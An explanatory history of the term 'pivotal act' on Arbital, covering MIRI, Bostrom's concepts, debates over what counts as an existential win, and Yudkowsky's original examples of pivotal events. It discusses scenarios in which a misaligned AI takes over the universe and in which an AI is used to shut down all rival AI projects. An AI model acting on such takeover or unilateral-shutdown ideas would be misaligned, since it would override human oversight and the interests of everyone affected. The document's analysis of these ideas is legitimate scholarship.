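# The origins of the term "pivotal act" in Arbital's AI alignment pages

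## Arbital, MIRI and the ideas the vocabulary assumed

In AI safety theory, a pivotal act is an action that makes a large positive difference to the world a billion years later. The standard example is programmers using their AI to shut down every rival AI project before one of those projects causes a catastrophe. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea on the reference website Arbital, where the page *Pivotal act* still gives the definition. He first called it a "pivotal event", a term that covered disasters as well as successes. He used it alongside a few related terms for the wins and losses of a whole civilization and for AI agents powerful enough to be "relevant" to the outcome.

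Raemon (2022), in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, dates the Arbital write-up to 2015. This is a single remark made seven years later, but it fits what the site's builder remembers.

### Arbital

The programmer Alexei Andreev built Arbital and wrote the fullest history of it, *Arbital postmortem* (Andreev, 2018). He warns that his memory for dates is poor, though Yudkowsky and two other members of the team reviewed the text before he posted it. In his account, Yudkowsky pitched the idea in the summer of 2014 as some kind of software for mapping knowledge. Andreev looked into earlier attempts, found a "huge graveyard" of them, and declined. He agreed in early January 2015, after failing to find a better idea for a startup. Yudkowsky supplied the vision and the design, and Andreev wrote all the code.

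The LessWrong team's *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025) describes Arbital as an intended successor to Wikipedia, and Yudkowsky wrote a 55-page document on how it would differ from everything before it. The plan was to start with explanations and then add debate, notifications, ratings and a karma system for users. Andreev wanted a for-profit consumer company, but thought that at worst he would build a tool useful only to Yudkowsky. For about the first year, that was roughly the result. A private beta for Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), opened only at the end of 2015, and no one else there began using it for many more months. So if Yudkowsky defined his strategic terms in 2015, he did so on a site with almost no audience and no other users there to dispute the definitions.

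The founders most wanted to explain AI safety, but they feared that a site full of it, mostly written by Yudkowsky, would never win general acceptance. After Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined in about April 2016, the team made mathematics its main topic. In August about nine investors put in $300,000, most of them because of Yudkowsky. At its peak the site had about a dozen regular writers and, as far as Andreev remembers, 50 to 200 readers a day. Most of those readers arrived through a redirect from Yudkowsky's old guide to Bayes' theorem, which suggests that few came for AI strategy.

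Mathematics did not bring in enough writers either, so the team turned to online discussion. LessWrong, the rationality forum where Yudkowsky had become known, had been declining since about 2013, and by 2015, according to a history on the EA Forum, its activity was a fraction of what it had been. In December 2016, alexei and Eric B proposed Arbital as its replacement in *Arbital as single conversational locus*. The team split up early the next year. Andreev announced in *What’s up with Arbital?* (2017) that neither explanations nor debate had worked, but that Yudkowsky was still writing his alignment pages there and relied heavily on the site's features. Andreev spent the rest of 2017 on a blogging platform, gave that up too, and by January 2018 was closing the company and handing the software to MIRI. LessWrong relaunched in late 2017 and took over Arbital's public pages in February 2025,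 when the old site barely loaded.

The LessWrong team put Yudkowsky's share of the surviving text at about a quarter of a million words, most of it on alignment. LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* dates the best of Arbital's writing to roughly 2015 to 2017 and names Nate Soares and Paul Christiano among the other authors.

Yudkowsky used Arbital as a reference work, and its mechanics shaped how he defined terms. Each page explained one concept. A one-line teaser, which the software labelled "clickbait", appeared under the title, and authors could add a short summary that popped up when a reader hovered over a link to the page. Links to pages that did not exist yet appeared in red. Arbital described its aim as a stock of modular pages that authors could reuse and build on. Pages could also be linked as parent and child. The site's help text reserved that relation for a "strong,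 inseparable connection" and offered tags for pages that only shared a topic.

The alignment pages had no set reading order, so a definition on one page often relied on terms that Yudkowsky had defined two or three links away. Someone who read a single page as an ordinary essay was likely to miss part of the meaning.

### MIRI, alignment and superintelligence

MIRI was a small nonprofit in Berkeley, formerly called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky had co-founded it and worked there as a research fellow. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put its budget at about $1 million a year, the same as that of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed.

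MIRI had only recently settled on technical research. In Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one of MIRI's leaders explained that for most of its history it had also worked on strategy, community-building and rationality training, which other groups had since taken over. Holden Karnofsky, a possible funder, asked whether MIRI should mainly be thinking about building its own "FAI" (friendly AI, the older name for an AI with good goals) or about publishing research for others to use. If MIRI took the first option seriously, it had a practical reason to ask what such an AI would be for.

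The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* divides the research into three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make sure that the agent helps programmers correct it, since the first designs will contain mistakes. The agenda defines an aligned system as a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. To choose problems, MIRI asked what it would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for instance with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. It then kept the problems that could be studied mathematically right away, that ordinary AI research would probably neglect, and that people could not safely leave to a machine.

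Yudkowsky's definition on Arbital was looser than the agenda's. It describes AI alignment as building artificially intelligent machines "such that running them is a good idea". An aligned system in the agenda's sense has good goals and pursues them. Arbital's definition could also include a machine with narrow abilities and modest orders, provided that switching it on turned out well. This difference matters for the strategic terms. Arbital used a separate name, the value alignment problem, for the narrower task of making an AI that itself prefers good outcomes, and treated that task as one part of alignment.

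MIRI's circle used "superintelligence" in the sense given by the EA Forum's entry, a cognitive system whose intellectual performance vastly exceeds that of any human across all relevant domains. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, describes it as "extremely powerful smarter-than-human" AI and argues that the most important issues lie there because more powerful minds have bigger effects on the world. He adds that being concerned about it does not mean expecting it soon. The Arbital pages cover a somewhat broader range of AI. According to *Advanced agent properties*, their subject is any machine intelligence potent enough to need special safety methods or to be decisive "in the big-picture scale of events". An AI could meet that description without being superintelligent, by learning new fields unaided or by understanding people well enough to manipulate them.

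### What Yudkowsky took from Bostrom

Arbital's pages openly credited Bostrom's influence. A static copy of the site describes Yudkowsky as the co-founder, with Bostrom, of "value alignment theory", and jokingly describes Bostrom as secretly the inventor of friendly AI. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the year of the pitch to Andreev, and Arbital recommended it as the best introduction in book form.

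The oldest of the borrowed ideas is existential risk. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom defined it as a risk that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or else drastically reduce what that life could ever achieve, with no chance of recovery. An existential catastrophe occurs when either of these happens. The second half of the definition matters most in Yudkowsky's pages, because it covers cases where a civilization survives but loses nearly everything. Forethought's *Better Futures* goes further and describes an existential catastrophe as a near-total loss of value.

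In *01-16-2014 conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), Karnofsky holds that the right concern is global catastrophic risk, a wider class than existential risk. A war that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would belong to that class without being existential. This disagreement matters for the Arbital vocabulary because a test that looks only at the world a billion years from now gives such a war no weight unless it changes where civilization ends up. A reader who agrees with Karnofsky will find the test far too coarse for ordinary decisions.

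Yudkowsky's reason for looking so far ahead is the cosmic endowment. LessWrong's copy of the Arbital pages describes it as all the stars that probes from Earth could reach, and so all the matter and energy that might one day become "life and fun". The expansion of the universe limits how many stars that is, because distant galaxies recede faster than any probe can follow. Bostrom estimated in *Superintelligence* that probes could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars at half the speed of light, and about 2 × 10^20 at 99 per cent of the speed of light.

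Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" compares the loss from colonising space late with the loss from never colonising it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of even one billion years is ten million. On a utilitarian view, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than ten million years. This calculation assumes that future lives count as much as present ones and that value grows in proportion to resources, and many philosophers reject one or the other. For someone who accepts both, it makes sense to measure events as Yudkowsky did, by their effect a billion years later rather than by the lives they save this decade.

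He combined the two ideas in his pages. One wording of the page "Value achievement dilemma", from its undated revision history on LessWrong, explains existential catastrophes as "our extermination or the corruption of the cosmic endowment". Its examples are the military use of nanotechnology, AIs with the wrong values, and "insane smart uploads", meaning human minds copied into computers and driven mad by enhancement.

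The third borrowing is a classification of advanced AIs by what people would ask of them. Bostrom's oracle answers questions. His genie carries out a command, then waits for another. His sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad, long-range goals in the world without further orders. Arbital has pages for all three, with some renaming. The genie became the "Task AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Yudkowsky regarded the sovereign as the hardest friendly AI to build and the one with the least moral hazard, by which he meant the temptation for its owners to misuse it. A machine that takes no further direction must have the right goals from the outset, but nobody can order it to give them power. A genie would be easier to build but more open to misuse, and much of Arbital's strategic writing concerns whether that tradeoff is worthwhile.

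Bostrom thought the difference between a genie and a sovereign was fairly small. A safe genie would have to follow the intention behind a command, not its literal words, and a machine that understood its master's wishes that well would already be close to a sovereign.

### Where the strategic pages sat

The strategic vocabulary took up one small corner of the alignment tree. The relevant branches, under the titles they have today, look like this:

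- AI alignment
  - Value achievement dilemma
    - Moral hazards in AGI development
    - Coordinative AI development hypothetical
    - Pivotal act
    - Cosmic endowment
    - Aligning an AGI adds significant development time
  - Relevant powerful agent

Arbital's page hierarchy reverses the hierarchy of the problems. *Value achievement dilemma* is a child page of *AI alignment*, but its outline of problems puts the dilemma at the top, which is how Earth-originating intelligent life can achieve an acceptable proportion of its potential value. Building AIs that are good to run is one approach to that problem, and making smarter humans is another. Yudkowsky was writing a reference work on alignment, so the page on the broader problem had to go under the page on the narrower one.

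The dilemma rests on an assumption that he credits to himself and Bostrom, though the text still contains a note to find the citation. It holds that intelligent life from Earth has two stable end states, extinction and superintelligence, and will eventually wander into one of them. A superintelligence would probably keep whatever goals it started with. If that is right, the values of the first one determine what happens to the endowment, and the events that deserve a special name are those that change which end state civilization reaches, or with which values. That is why "Pivotal act" is filed under this page. If history could instead keep branching and correcting itself for thousands of years after the first superintelligence, few single events would count as pivotal.

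Arbital's page *Relevant powerful agent* is filed elsewhere under "AI alignment", although it depends on the same dilemma. The page counts an agent as relevant only if its existence can bring about good or bad outcomes on this scale. Yudkowsky noted beside the definition that a better word might help.

Readers today see later versions of all these texts. The "Pivotal act" page changed its title and its central definition in November 2021, and *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, by Yudkowsky and Bagiński, is marked as last updated on 5 November 2025. Older wording can be found in the revision histories on LessWrong, most of them undated, and in a static copy of Arbital. According to *Arbital scrape v2*, a reader who found the live site too slow to use made this copy by saving the whole site as plain web pages. In that copy, the page under "Value achievement dilemma" still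 has the title "Pivotal event".

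## What counted as a win for civilization

*Value achievement dilemma* never defines a "win", so readers must infer the meaning from Yudkowsky's account of the ways civilization's story can end.

### Two end states

According to Arbital, extinction would be stable because new intelligent life would be unlikely to arise on Earth, especially if the old kind had wrecked the ecosphere as it died out. A superintelligent civilization would presumably spread through the universe and stay superintelligent for as long as physics allowed. Yudkowsky calls these two end states attractors, a term from dynamical systems for conditions that a system falls into and does not leave, and he treats any other condition, including the present one, as temporary.

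The page doesn't rule out a third stable state. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives the example of a nuclear war that might leave survivors who never rebuild an advanced society. Yudkowsky's timescale excludes most such cases, since few of them would last a billion years. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, by the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), describes a totalitarian regime that rules the Earth for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and nobody survives. On Arbital's scheme, this civilization wandered into extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the worst of the damage came much earlier, when the regime took power and closed off any escape, which suggests that a civilization can lose long before it reaches its end state.

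An agent deciding whether to change its goals will judge the change by its current goals, so the change will usually look like a bad idea. Early versions of the page, which survive in the revision history on LessWrong, named this argument after Gandhi, who in a thought experiment refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. The claim in those versions was that any sufficiently advanced agent "will" be stable in its motivations, but Yudkowsky later softened this to "very likely".

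If he is right, a superintelligence will keep pursuing the same goal for billions of years, whether that goal is something good or making paperclips. "Something good" could be a love of fun, or whatever the creators' civilization would want after thinking its values through. According to Arbital's page on pivotal acts, enough unhurried research on alignment could make the difference between an AI that achieves about 100 per cent of possible value and one that achieves about 0 per cent.

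Stability alone does not support Yudkowsky's claim that the future will end near full value or near none. It implies only that the first superintelligence keeps its goals, whatever they are. An AI built to give half the galaxies to people and turn the other half into paperclips would keep that goal too, and the future would end up at about 50 per cent of full value. Yudkowsky's claim also requires such in-between goals to be rare, but he does not argue for this on the page. He lumps the bad outcomes together as an "equivalence class" of paperclip maximizers.

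### Routes to a good end

The page lists some ways to miss the good outcome. Careless developers or, much less likely, malicious ones could build a misaligned AI that rapidly makes itself more intelligent. Engineered viruses could destroy so much of civilization that the survivors die out before reaching advanced technology. Rival powers with nanotechnology could fight a war that extinguishes all life.

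The Arbital page also lists events that might lead to the good outcome. A fully aligned autonomous AI would do so directly. A Task AGI could do so indirectly, if it were powerful enough to stop anyone from creating a hostile AI. The third route is to make smarter humans, perhaps as individuals or as a cluster of 64 people linked by brain-computer interfaces. Yudkowsky requires these people to be "able and motivated to solve the AI alignment problem".

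The early drafts were more open on this point. According to one summary, creating an aligned agent would solve the dilemma, "but so, conceivably, might intelligence-enhanced humans". The drafts also describe success as "successfully turning the stars into a happy civilization", which is the closest Yudkowsky comes to describing a win in plain words. A later edit to the opening paragraph added the Task AGI, which could "change the nature of the gameboard" even if it were only narrowly aligned and could not solve the whole problem. The addition makes clear that a first success can be partial, as long as it leaves people able to solve the rest.

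### The double test

Yudkowsky uses the dilemma to set two requirements for any alternative to building aligned AI. The alternative must be easier or safer than the easiest form of alignment that would still be pivotal, meaning that it would greatly change the far future. It must also change the situation enough to open "a clear path to victory".

The first condition is stricter than it looks, because the comparison is with the least demanding version of alignment that would be sufficient. That version might be a Task AGI with one narrow job, which should be far easier to build than a machine with perfect values. Human enhancement could fail this condition, since Yudkowsky warns that the enhanced people might go mad or turn out evil.

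Plenty of safe proposals fail the second condition. The page's main example is an AI restricted to proving theorems, for which nobody has a world-saving use. An early draft included another example, since cut, of a genie that cannot modify itself and may model only physical systems, not people or other minds. The obvious plan is to have it build nanotechnology and use that to shut down every other AI project gently, for instance by copying the software and then sealing the hardware. But a machine that cannot model agents may be unable to identify which projects to shut down. Its owners could still use it to heal the sick and feed the hungry, which Yudkowsky calls "a conventional good", but he says this reveals no path to victory.

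Small details determine whether such a machine qualifies as pivotal. Arbital's page on pivotal acts describes a similar genie that is also barred from modelling human minds in great detail. This one can understand an order to build a brain scanner and carry it out without simulating whole brains as test cases. Its owners copy fifty researchers into computers, run them at 10,000 times normal speed and give them practically unlimited time to work on alignment. This genie qualifies even though the researchers might still fail.

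Applying the second condition means supposing that a plan has worked and then looking for a known next step. This helps catch projects that are safe but lead nowhere, though it is a poor way to judge partial help. A treaty that raised the chance of a good future from 30 to 35 per cent would be enormously valuable by Yudkowsky's own standards, yet it would open no clear path to victory. This objection only partly applies to his claim, because he says only that such a measure is not a plausible "policy alternative" to solving alignment, and it could still be worth doing alongside that work.

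### Is 90 per cent a win?

Arbital's wording varies on how much of civilization's potential value must be achieved to count as a win. The one-line teaser for the dilemma page uses "most", the outline of problems uses "an acceptable proportion", and the passage on the double test uses "almost all". A future with 60 per cent of that value would meet the first standard but not the last.

The phrase "existential win" does not help clarify what counted as a win, because it is not Arbital's. The page *Pivotal act* uses "win" and "winning", and the full phrase does not appear there, on the dilemma page, or in the dilemma page's revision history. It does appear in a 2021 forum discussion, but a MIRI employee responded by asking for its definition, so it was evidently not a standard term even then.

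That discussion was about a survey in which the MIRI employee had asked about 117 people working on long-term AI risk for the probability that the future's value would be "drastically less than it could have been". Of these, 44 had replied. One reader did not know how to classify a future 99.9 per cent as good as the best possible one, because the relative loss is tiny but a thousandth of an astronomical quantity is still astronomical. The employee had meant a large relative loss, so losing one galaxy would not be an existential catastrophe, but losing a tenth of all the reachable galaxies clearly would.

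The reader thought that some longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the far future, would regard achieving 90 per cent of possible value as "basically an existential win". The author agreed that it would be a win in the sense that humanity would have overcome some of the dangers it now faces. But the author also classed it as an existential catastrophe, so it would not be a win if the word meant avoiding any such catastrophe.

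Bostrom's definition cannot settle this because it does not specify how large a loss counts as "drastic". The reader tried to derive a threshold from the exchange rate between risk and delay in "Astronomical Waste", under which a century's delay loses about one ten-millionth of the future's value. Bostrom did not regard delays of that length as existential catastrophes, so the threshold must be higher. But a 10 per cent loss is a million times larger, so this lower bound does not show whether such a loss would qualify.

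Other writers have put the threshold elsewhere. Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She suggests that either 50 or 90 per cent would be a reasonable fraction, and she thinks the vagueness is desirable because the concept itself is vague. With either figure, losing a tenth of that value would not count as an existential catastrophe.

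A prediction market on how AI might turn out well, reproduced in Mantic's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, defines "okay" as reaching at least 20 per cent of the maximum attainable value without existing humans dying or suffering some other awful fate. Arbital's measure has no such condition for existing humans, so killing everyone now alive would make little difference a billion years later if a splendid civilization followed.

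Some people objected to the 20 per cent figure because they saw hundreds of galaxies full of happy humans as a fine result, even if that was a tiny fraction of the maximum. One of them compared it to surviving Russian roulette while holding a losing lottery ticket. The reply was that the difference between a millionth and a fifth of the universe would feel very real to anyone living with the smaller share. The two sides disagreed about whether value grows in proportion to resources. If it does, dropping from a fifth of the universe to a millionth is a much greater loss than dropping from a millionth to nothing. The reverse is true if people care mainly that humanity survives and flourishes somewhere.

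### Existential eucatastrophe

The MIRI employee was comparing the 90 per cent future with the best one possible. Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead use what one could have expected beforehand as their baseline. They were unhappy with Bostrom's reliance on lost "potential" because potential is not binary. If a regime takes over the world but leaves a slight chance of escape, it is unclear whether humanity's potential has been lost. They propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Under this definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe as soon as it happens, and losing the last hope of escape later would be a second one.

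The opposite of an existential catastrophe is an existential eucatastrophe, an event after which there is much more expected value than before. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of fairy tales. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's candidates include the origin of life and an escape from the regime in their example.

If humanity has equal chances of a perfect future and a worthless one, the expected value of its future is 50 per cent of the perfect future's value. An event that guaranteed 90 per cent would raise that expected value by four-fifths. Greaves requires an increase comparable to or greater than the existing expected value, so this event would plausibly be a eucatastrophe. Measured against the perfect future, the same event loses a tenth of the value. Both parties to the 2021 exchange could therefore be right, provided that each stated which baseline they were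 using.

A eucatastrophe improves the odds of a good outcome but can be undone by later events, whereas a win in Arbital's sense is settled. Whether an event counts as a eucatastrophe also depends on how likely success was beforehand. Greaves points out that if a good outcome is already almost certain, securing it adds little, though losing it would be a catastrophe. If failure is almost certain, success would be a eucatastrophe and failure would change little. Aligned superintelligence would be a eucatastrophe to someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky became, and close to business as usual to an optimist.

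### The case against all-or-nothing value

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Assadi reject the idea that outcomes divide sharply into two kinds. They argue against Bostrom's rule of thumb "Maxipok", which tells people pursuing the impartial good to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. They argue that the rule makes sense only under an assumption they call Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, futures cluster either near zero value or near some very high value, with little in between, and no action can move the future out of those clusters.

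To show what is at stake they split the benefit of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Catastrophe counts as zero. For an action *x* and a baseline *b* in which one does nothing useful, the gain is:

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making a surviving future better. If Dichotomy is true, the second term is always small.

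They then describe a counterexample in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but it would also make the future 5 per cent worse by locking in more authoritarian control and less moral diversity. If *K* is the value of the future when humanity survives without that government, maxipok recommends the government even though it lowers expected value from 0.99 × *K* to 0.95 × *K*.

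MacAskill and Assadi consider several defences of Dichotomy, including Bostrom's own argument that many sufficiently good civilizations would improve over time until they were close to the best possible. They doubt this, because an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid finding out. An economic argument in Bostrom's favour is that people's selfish wants are soon satisfied, so very rich people with even a weak wish to do good would eventually spend almost everything on it. But some selfish wants never run out, and people who spend on morality may have the wrong morality and, for example, fill the galaxies with temples to their god.

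A defender could instead say that value has a ceiling, so that any decent future comes close to it. The ceiling would have to be low enough for most surviving civilizations to reach and high enough for the present world to be far below it. Suffering also seems to have no similar limit. MacAskill and Assadi use a figure of about 10²² reachable star systems. If one happy solar system contains nearly all the good possible, while misery can grow with every star, then even a minuscule chance of a universe optimized for misery would make human survival bad in expectation, so this view would poorly support a rule about preventing extinction.

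The defence closest to Yudkowsky's picture is that the best use of resources is vastly better than almost any other likely use, perhaps by a factor of a thousand, so a future that misses it would be worth almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. In one survey, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which is some evidence of extreme peaks in intensity. Research on perception suggests the opposite, since sensation tends to grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus.

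Even if the best use is that much better, different groups may divide the universe between them. If a third of the stars go to people who put them to the best use, the future has about a third of its possible value. Yudkowsky's argument from stable goals doesn't account for this. MacAskill and Assadi also expect advanced AI to preserve goals and institutions indefinitely, but they conclude that partial successes would therefore last, and that a small improvement made before the lock-in could be worth as much as a reduction in existential risk.

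They make a weaker argument that someone unsure whether futures are dichotomous should expect a spread of outcomes, because averaging a two-peaked distribution with a smoother one fills in the middle. They admit that this fails if the stakes are much higher in the worlds where Dichotomy is true.

### What can be said in reply

Bostrom made a more modest claim than the one being criticized. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is useful "to the extent that" likely scenarios are either very good or very bad, and less useful otherwise. MacAskill and Assadi also do not dispute the bottom of Arbital's scale, since they too count a misaligned superintelligence that produces a future of near-zero value as an existential catastrophe. They object to the upper end, where "win" covers everything from an acceptable share of the possible value to nearly all of it.

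A pessimist can also reply with their own formula, which multiplies the gain from a better future by the probability of having one. The five people in the 2021 survey who gave MIRI as their affiliation estimated, on average, an 80 per cent chance of a drastic loss of value because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended. If humanity has a 20 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, a world government that raised this to 21 per cent but made the future 5 per cent worse would leave expected value almost unchanged, at 0.1995 × *K* instead of 0.2 × *K*. If the initial chance were below 19 per cent, the same one-point increase would make the government the better choice. For someone with the MIRI respondents' expectations, treating the future as won or lost is a tolerable approximation even if value is continuous, but the approximation gets worse as the outlook improves.

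The approximation is riskiest when the act that prevents catastrophe also decides who holds power afterwards. MacAskill and Assadi want no single country or company to predominate in the institutions that govern advanced AI, and they warn that even ten years of dictatorship could be enough to make it permanent. A project that used its Task AGI to shut down all its rivals would gain that predominance. Yudkowsky knew of this moral hazard, and Arbital gives the example of owners who declare themselves God-Emperor, but the double test does not depend on who controls the AGI.

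## The original definition of a pivotal event

An alternative to aligned AI passes the double test only if it changes humanity's overall situation. Arbital's dilemma page refers readers to the page on pivotal events for more on what that means. Until November 2021, that page used the word "pivotal" for events that "will make a large difference a billion years later", particularly the development of sufficiently advanced AIs. The difference could be good or bad, so an AI that turned every reachable galaxy into paperclips was as pivotal as an event that saved those galaxies.

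The old wording survives in a LessWrong comment of that month, whose writer quoted the page and then edited it. This was the last wording before the change, so parts of it may be later than 2015. Yudkowsky presented "pivotal" as a guarded term, meaning that he asked readers not to stretch it. He added that a pivotal event "upsets the current gameboard", which it can do in any of three ways:

- It decisively settles a win or a loss.
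- It drastically changes the probability of a win or a loss.
- It changes the future conditions that determine whether civilization wins or loses.

### How the three branches fit together

Yudkowsky evidently intends the billion-year test to count only differences in how much value civilization achieves. Taken literally, the test would make almost every event pivotal. A traffic jam that changes which couples have children, for example, also changes who lives in every later generation, and so greatly changes the details of the far future.

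"Difference" has to mean a difference in expected value. Suppose an event raises the chance of a win from 10 to 90 per cent and civilization loses anyway. A billion years later the universe may look just as it would have without the event, yet the event is pivotal under the second branch. On that reading, the first branch is the extreme case of the second, in which the probability of a win moves to 0 or 1.

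The third branch is harder to reconcile with the billion-year test, which the branches are supposed to explain. Suppose two governments take over AI development from a dozen companies, and the chance of a win is 30 per cent both before and after. The contest has different players and rules, but the expected value of the future is the same, so the event satisfies the third branch and fails the test.

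Yudkowsky doesn't discuss such a case, but he describes one of his examples as "a hinge where the optimum strategy was drastically different before versus after", which suggests that he had in mind events after which people should change their plans. The page's old teaser, which still appears in Arbital's *By Editor* index, also suggests this with its question about which types of AI could "drastically change the nature of the further game". The summary that replaced the old one in 2021 has no equivalent of the third branch.

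### The examples

The old page listed six pivotal events, five non-pivotal ones and two borderline cases. Yudkowsky did not match these examples to the branches, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

| Event | Yudkowsky's verdict | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds an AI without aligned values and it takes over the universe | Pivotal | Settles a loss |
| A complete, very fine-grained brain scan reveals the brain's main algorithms, which rapidly leads to a misaligned brain-like AI | Pivotal | Settles a loss |
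| Enhancement makes the best enhanced humans qualitatively smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones | Pivotal | Changes the conditions, and probably the probability |
| People upload human minds and run them at speeds closer to an AI's | Pivotal | Changes the conditions and the probability |
| Someone prevents the origin of all hostile superintelligences, perhaps only for a time | Pivotal | Changes the probability, or the conditions if the effect is temporary |
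| Nanotechnology gives its operators a direct route to enhancement, uploads or prevention | Pivotal | The same as the event it leads to |
| A unified world government closely monitors dangerous technologies | Borderline | Might change the conditions |
| A widely used gene therapy brings anyone up to an IQ of at least 120 | Borderline | Might change the probability |
| Someone cures cancer | Not pivotal | None |
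| Someone proves the Riemann hypothesis | Not pivotal | None |
| A very expensive treatment adds 5 IQ points, but not reliably for people who are already very smart | Not pivotal | None |
| Someone makes a billion dollars on the stock market | Not pivotal | None |
| Robotic cars put drivers out of work, and bad economic policy keeps them from finding new jobs | Not pivotal | None |

The four good events on this list all leave people with more work to do before a good outcome is secure, while the two bad ones are final. A fully aligned autonomous AI would secure a good outcome, but Yudkowsky left it off this list, though he mentions one on the dilemma page.

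In the brain scan entry, the loss comes from the AI that someone later builds with the results, not from the scan itself. The word "rapidly" matters because a slower chain of events would give people time to intervene. Nanotechnology also counts because of what it leads to, provided there is a direct route from it to another event on the list. An event can therefore be pivotal because of its consequences if the connection is short and reliable enough.

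Making money does not meet that condition. Yudkowsky counted making a billion dollars as non-pivotal, even though it would have funded an organization of MIRI's size for centuries. Someone might use the money to bring about a pivotal event, but having it would not directly cause one.

Three of the entries concern intelligence, and together they show that he cared about the top of the distribution. On the usual scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about nine people in ten score below 120. The gene therapy would therefore raise the intelligence of most of humanity, yet it is only a borderline case. Making people smarter than anyone has ever been clearly qualifies, even if it involves only a handful of them. This fits the belief that alignment is a very hard research problem. If progress is limited by what the best researchers can understand, bringing everyone else up to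 120 gives them more colleagues without raising that limit. Someone who thought the main obstacle was public understanding or the quality of governments would probably rank the two events the other way round.

Yudkowsky did not explain why a world government is a borderline case. One possible reason is that its effect depends on how long it lasts. A government that kept dangerous AI from ever appearing would change the far future enormously, but one that collapsed after fifty years might leave the world facing the same problem.

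The page on pivotal acts also describes a mass malfunction in which robotic cars deliberately run over pedestrians. Afterwards humanity "buries its dead, picks itself up, and moves on". Arbital does not count this as an existential catastrophe, even though it might influence later AI development. The malfunction is a small version of the disaster Karnofsky had in mind when he argued for worrying about a wider class of catastrophes.

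### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

The page discusses the upload example at the greatest length. Each of the fifty uploaded researchers lives through 10,000 years per calendar year, so together they do 500,000 researcher-years of work in that time, compared with fifty for the same number of ordinary researchers. Yudkowsky writes of "decades or centuries" of unrushed research. Each upload lives through about 27 years per calendar day, so this research would take between a day and a few weeks.

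The total amount of work matters less than how much of it can be done in sequence. Half a million ordinary people working for a year would also produce 500,000 researcher-years, but they could not do in that year any work that depended on results they did not yet have. Suppose solving alignment takes fifty steps, each of which depends on the one before it and takes a year of thought. Ordinary researchers would need fifty years no matter how many of them there were, while the uploads would need less than two days.

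The example also assumes a particular kind of research. Only the uploads' minds run faster, so a computer experiment that takes a week would seem to them to last about 190 years. The speedup would help them greatly with mathematics and theory, the work that MIRI had chosen to do, and far less with research that required training large systems and observing how they behaved.

Yudkowsky emphasizes that uploading the researchers "would not of itself save the world or destroy it". Without the upload, the fifty would be in an arms race with the rest of the world at equal speed, with little time to check their work. After it, a rival project a year from completion would seem 10,000 years away to them, so their best strategy would change from hurrying to being careful. That makes the upload pivotal under the third branch and, hopefully, under the second as well.

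Uploading fifty researchers and leaving them alone together for thousands of years might turn out badly. Yudkowsky counted mad uploads among the possible catastrophes, and the group could go wrong in ways that nobody has had a chance to study. The event would still be pivotal under the original definition, because it would have large consequences whether the researchers saved the world or went mad. People could therefore agree that it was pivotal before they agreed on whether it was wise.

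### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky also explains the term with a deck of cards, an analogy he uses to answer an argument about consumers. The argument is that companies will develop voice-operated assistants because most people want those and have no use for general AI. He replies that building assistants does not stop anyone from building general AI later, and that research will continue and produce more powerful AIs no matter how many chess programs and trading systems come first.

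In the metaphor, superintelligences are aces and all lesser AIs are other cards. Red aces are the good outcomes. Someone deals from the deck until an ace or another card that stops the game appears. Dealing ends with the first ace because, in Yudkowsky's view, the first superintelligence determines what happens to everything else.

He gives no formula, but the metaphor implies one. Let the deck contain *r* red aces, *b* black aces and *n* other cards in random order. Removing the other cards would leave the aces in the same order as before, and each ace is equally likely to come first in that order. So the chance that a red ace comes first is:

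*r* / (*r* + *b*)

The number *n* affects only the wait, not the odds. The first ace turns up on average at position (*n* + *r* + *b* + 1) / (*r* + *b* + 1). With one red ace, nine black aces and 90 other cards, that is about the ninth card. With 990 other cards, it is the 91st. The chance that the first ace is red is 10 per cent both times. Voice assistants are irrelevant in this sense, because adding them to the deck or removing them changes how long people wait but not the odds.

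Yudkowsky then considers several special cards, one of which changes the aces in the rest of the deck from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red. This improves the odds of a win 81-fold, from 1 to 9 to 9 to 1. He calls this card pivotal and offers it as a metaphor for the hoped-for result of the upload, "even though the game is not then stopped and assigned a score".

Another card raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent, which is like turning one black ace red in a set of 100 aces. This improves the odds by a factor of only 1.04, and Yudkowsky considers the card highly desirable but not pivotal.

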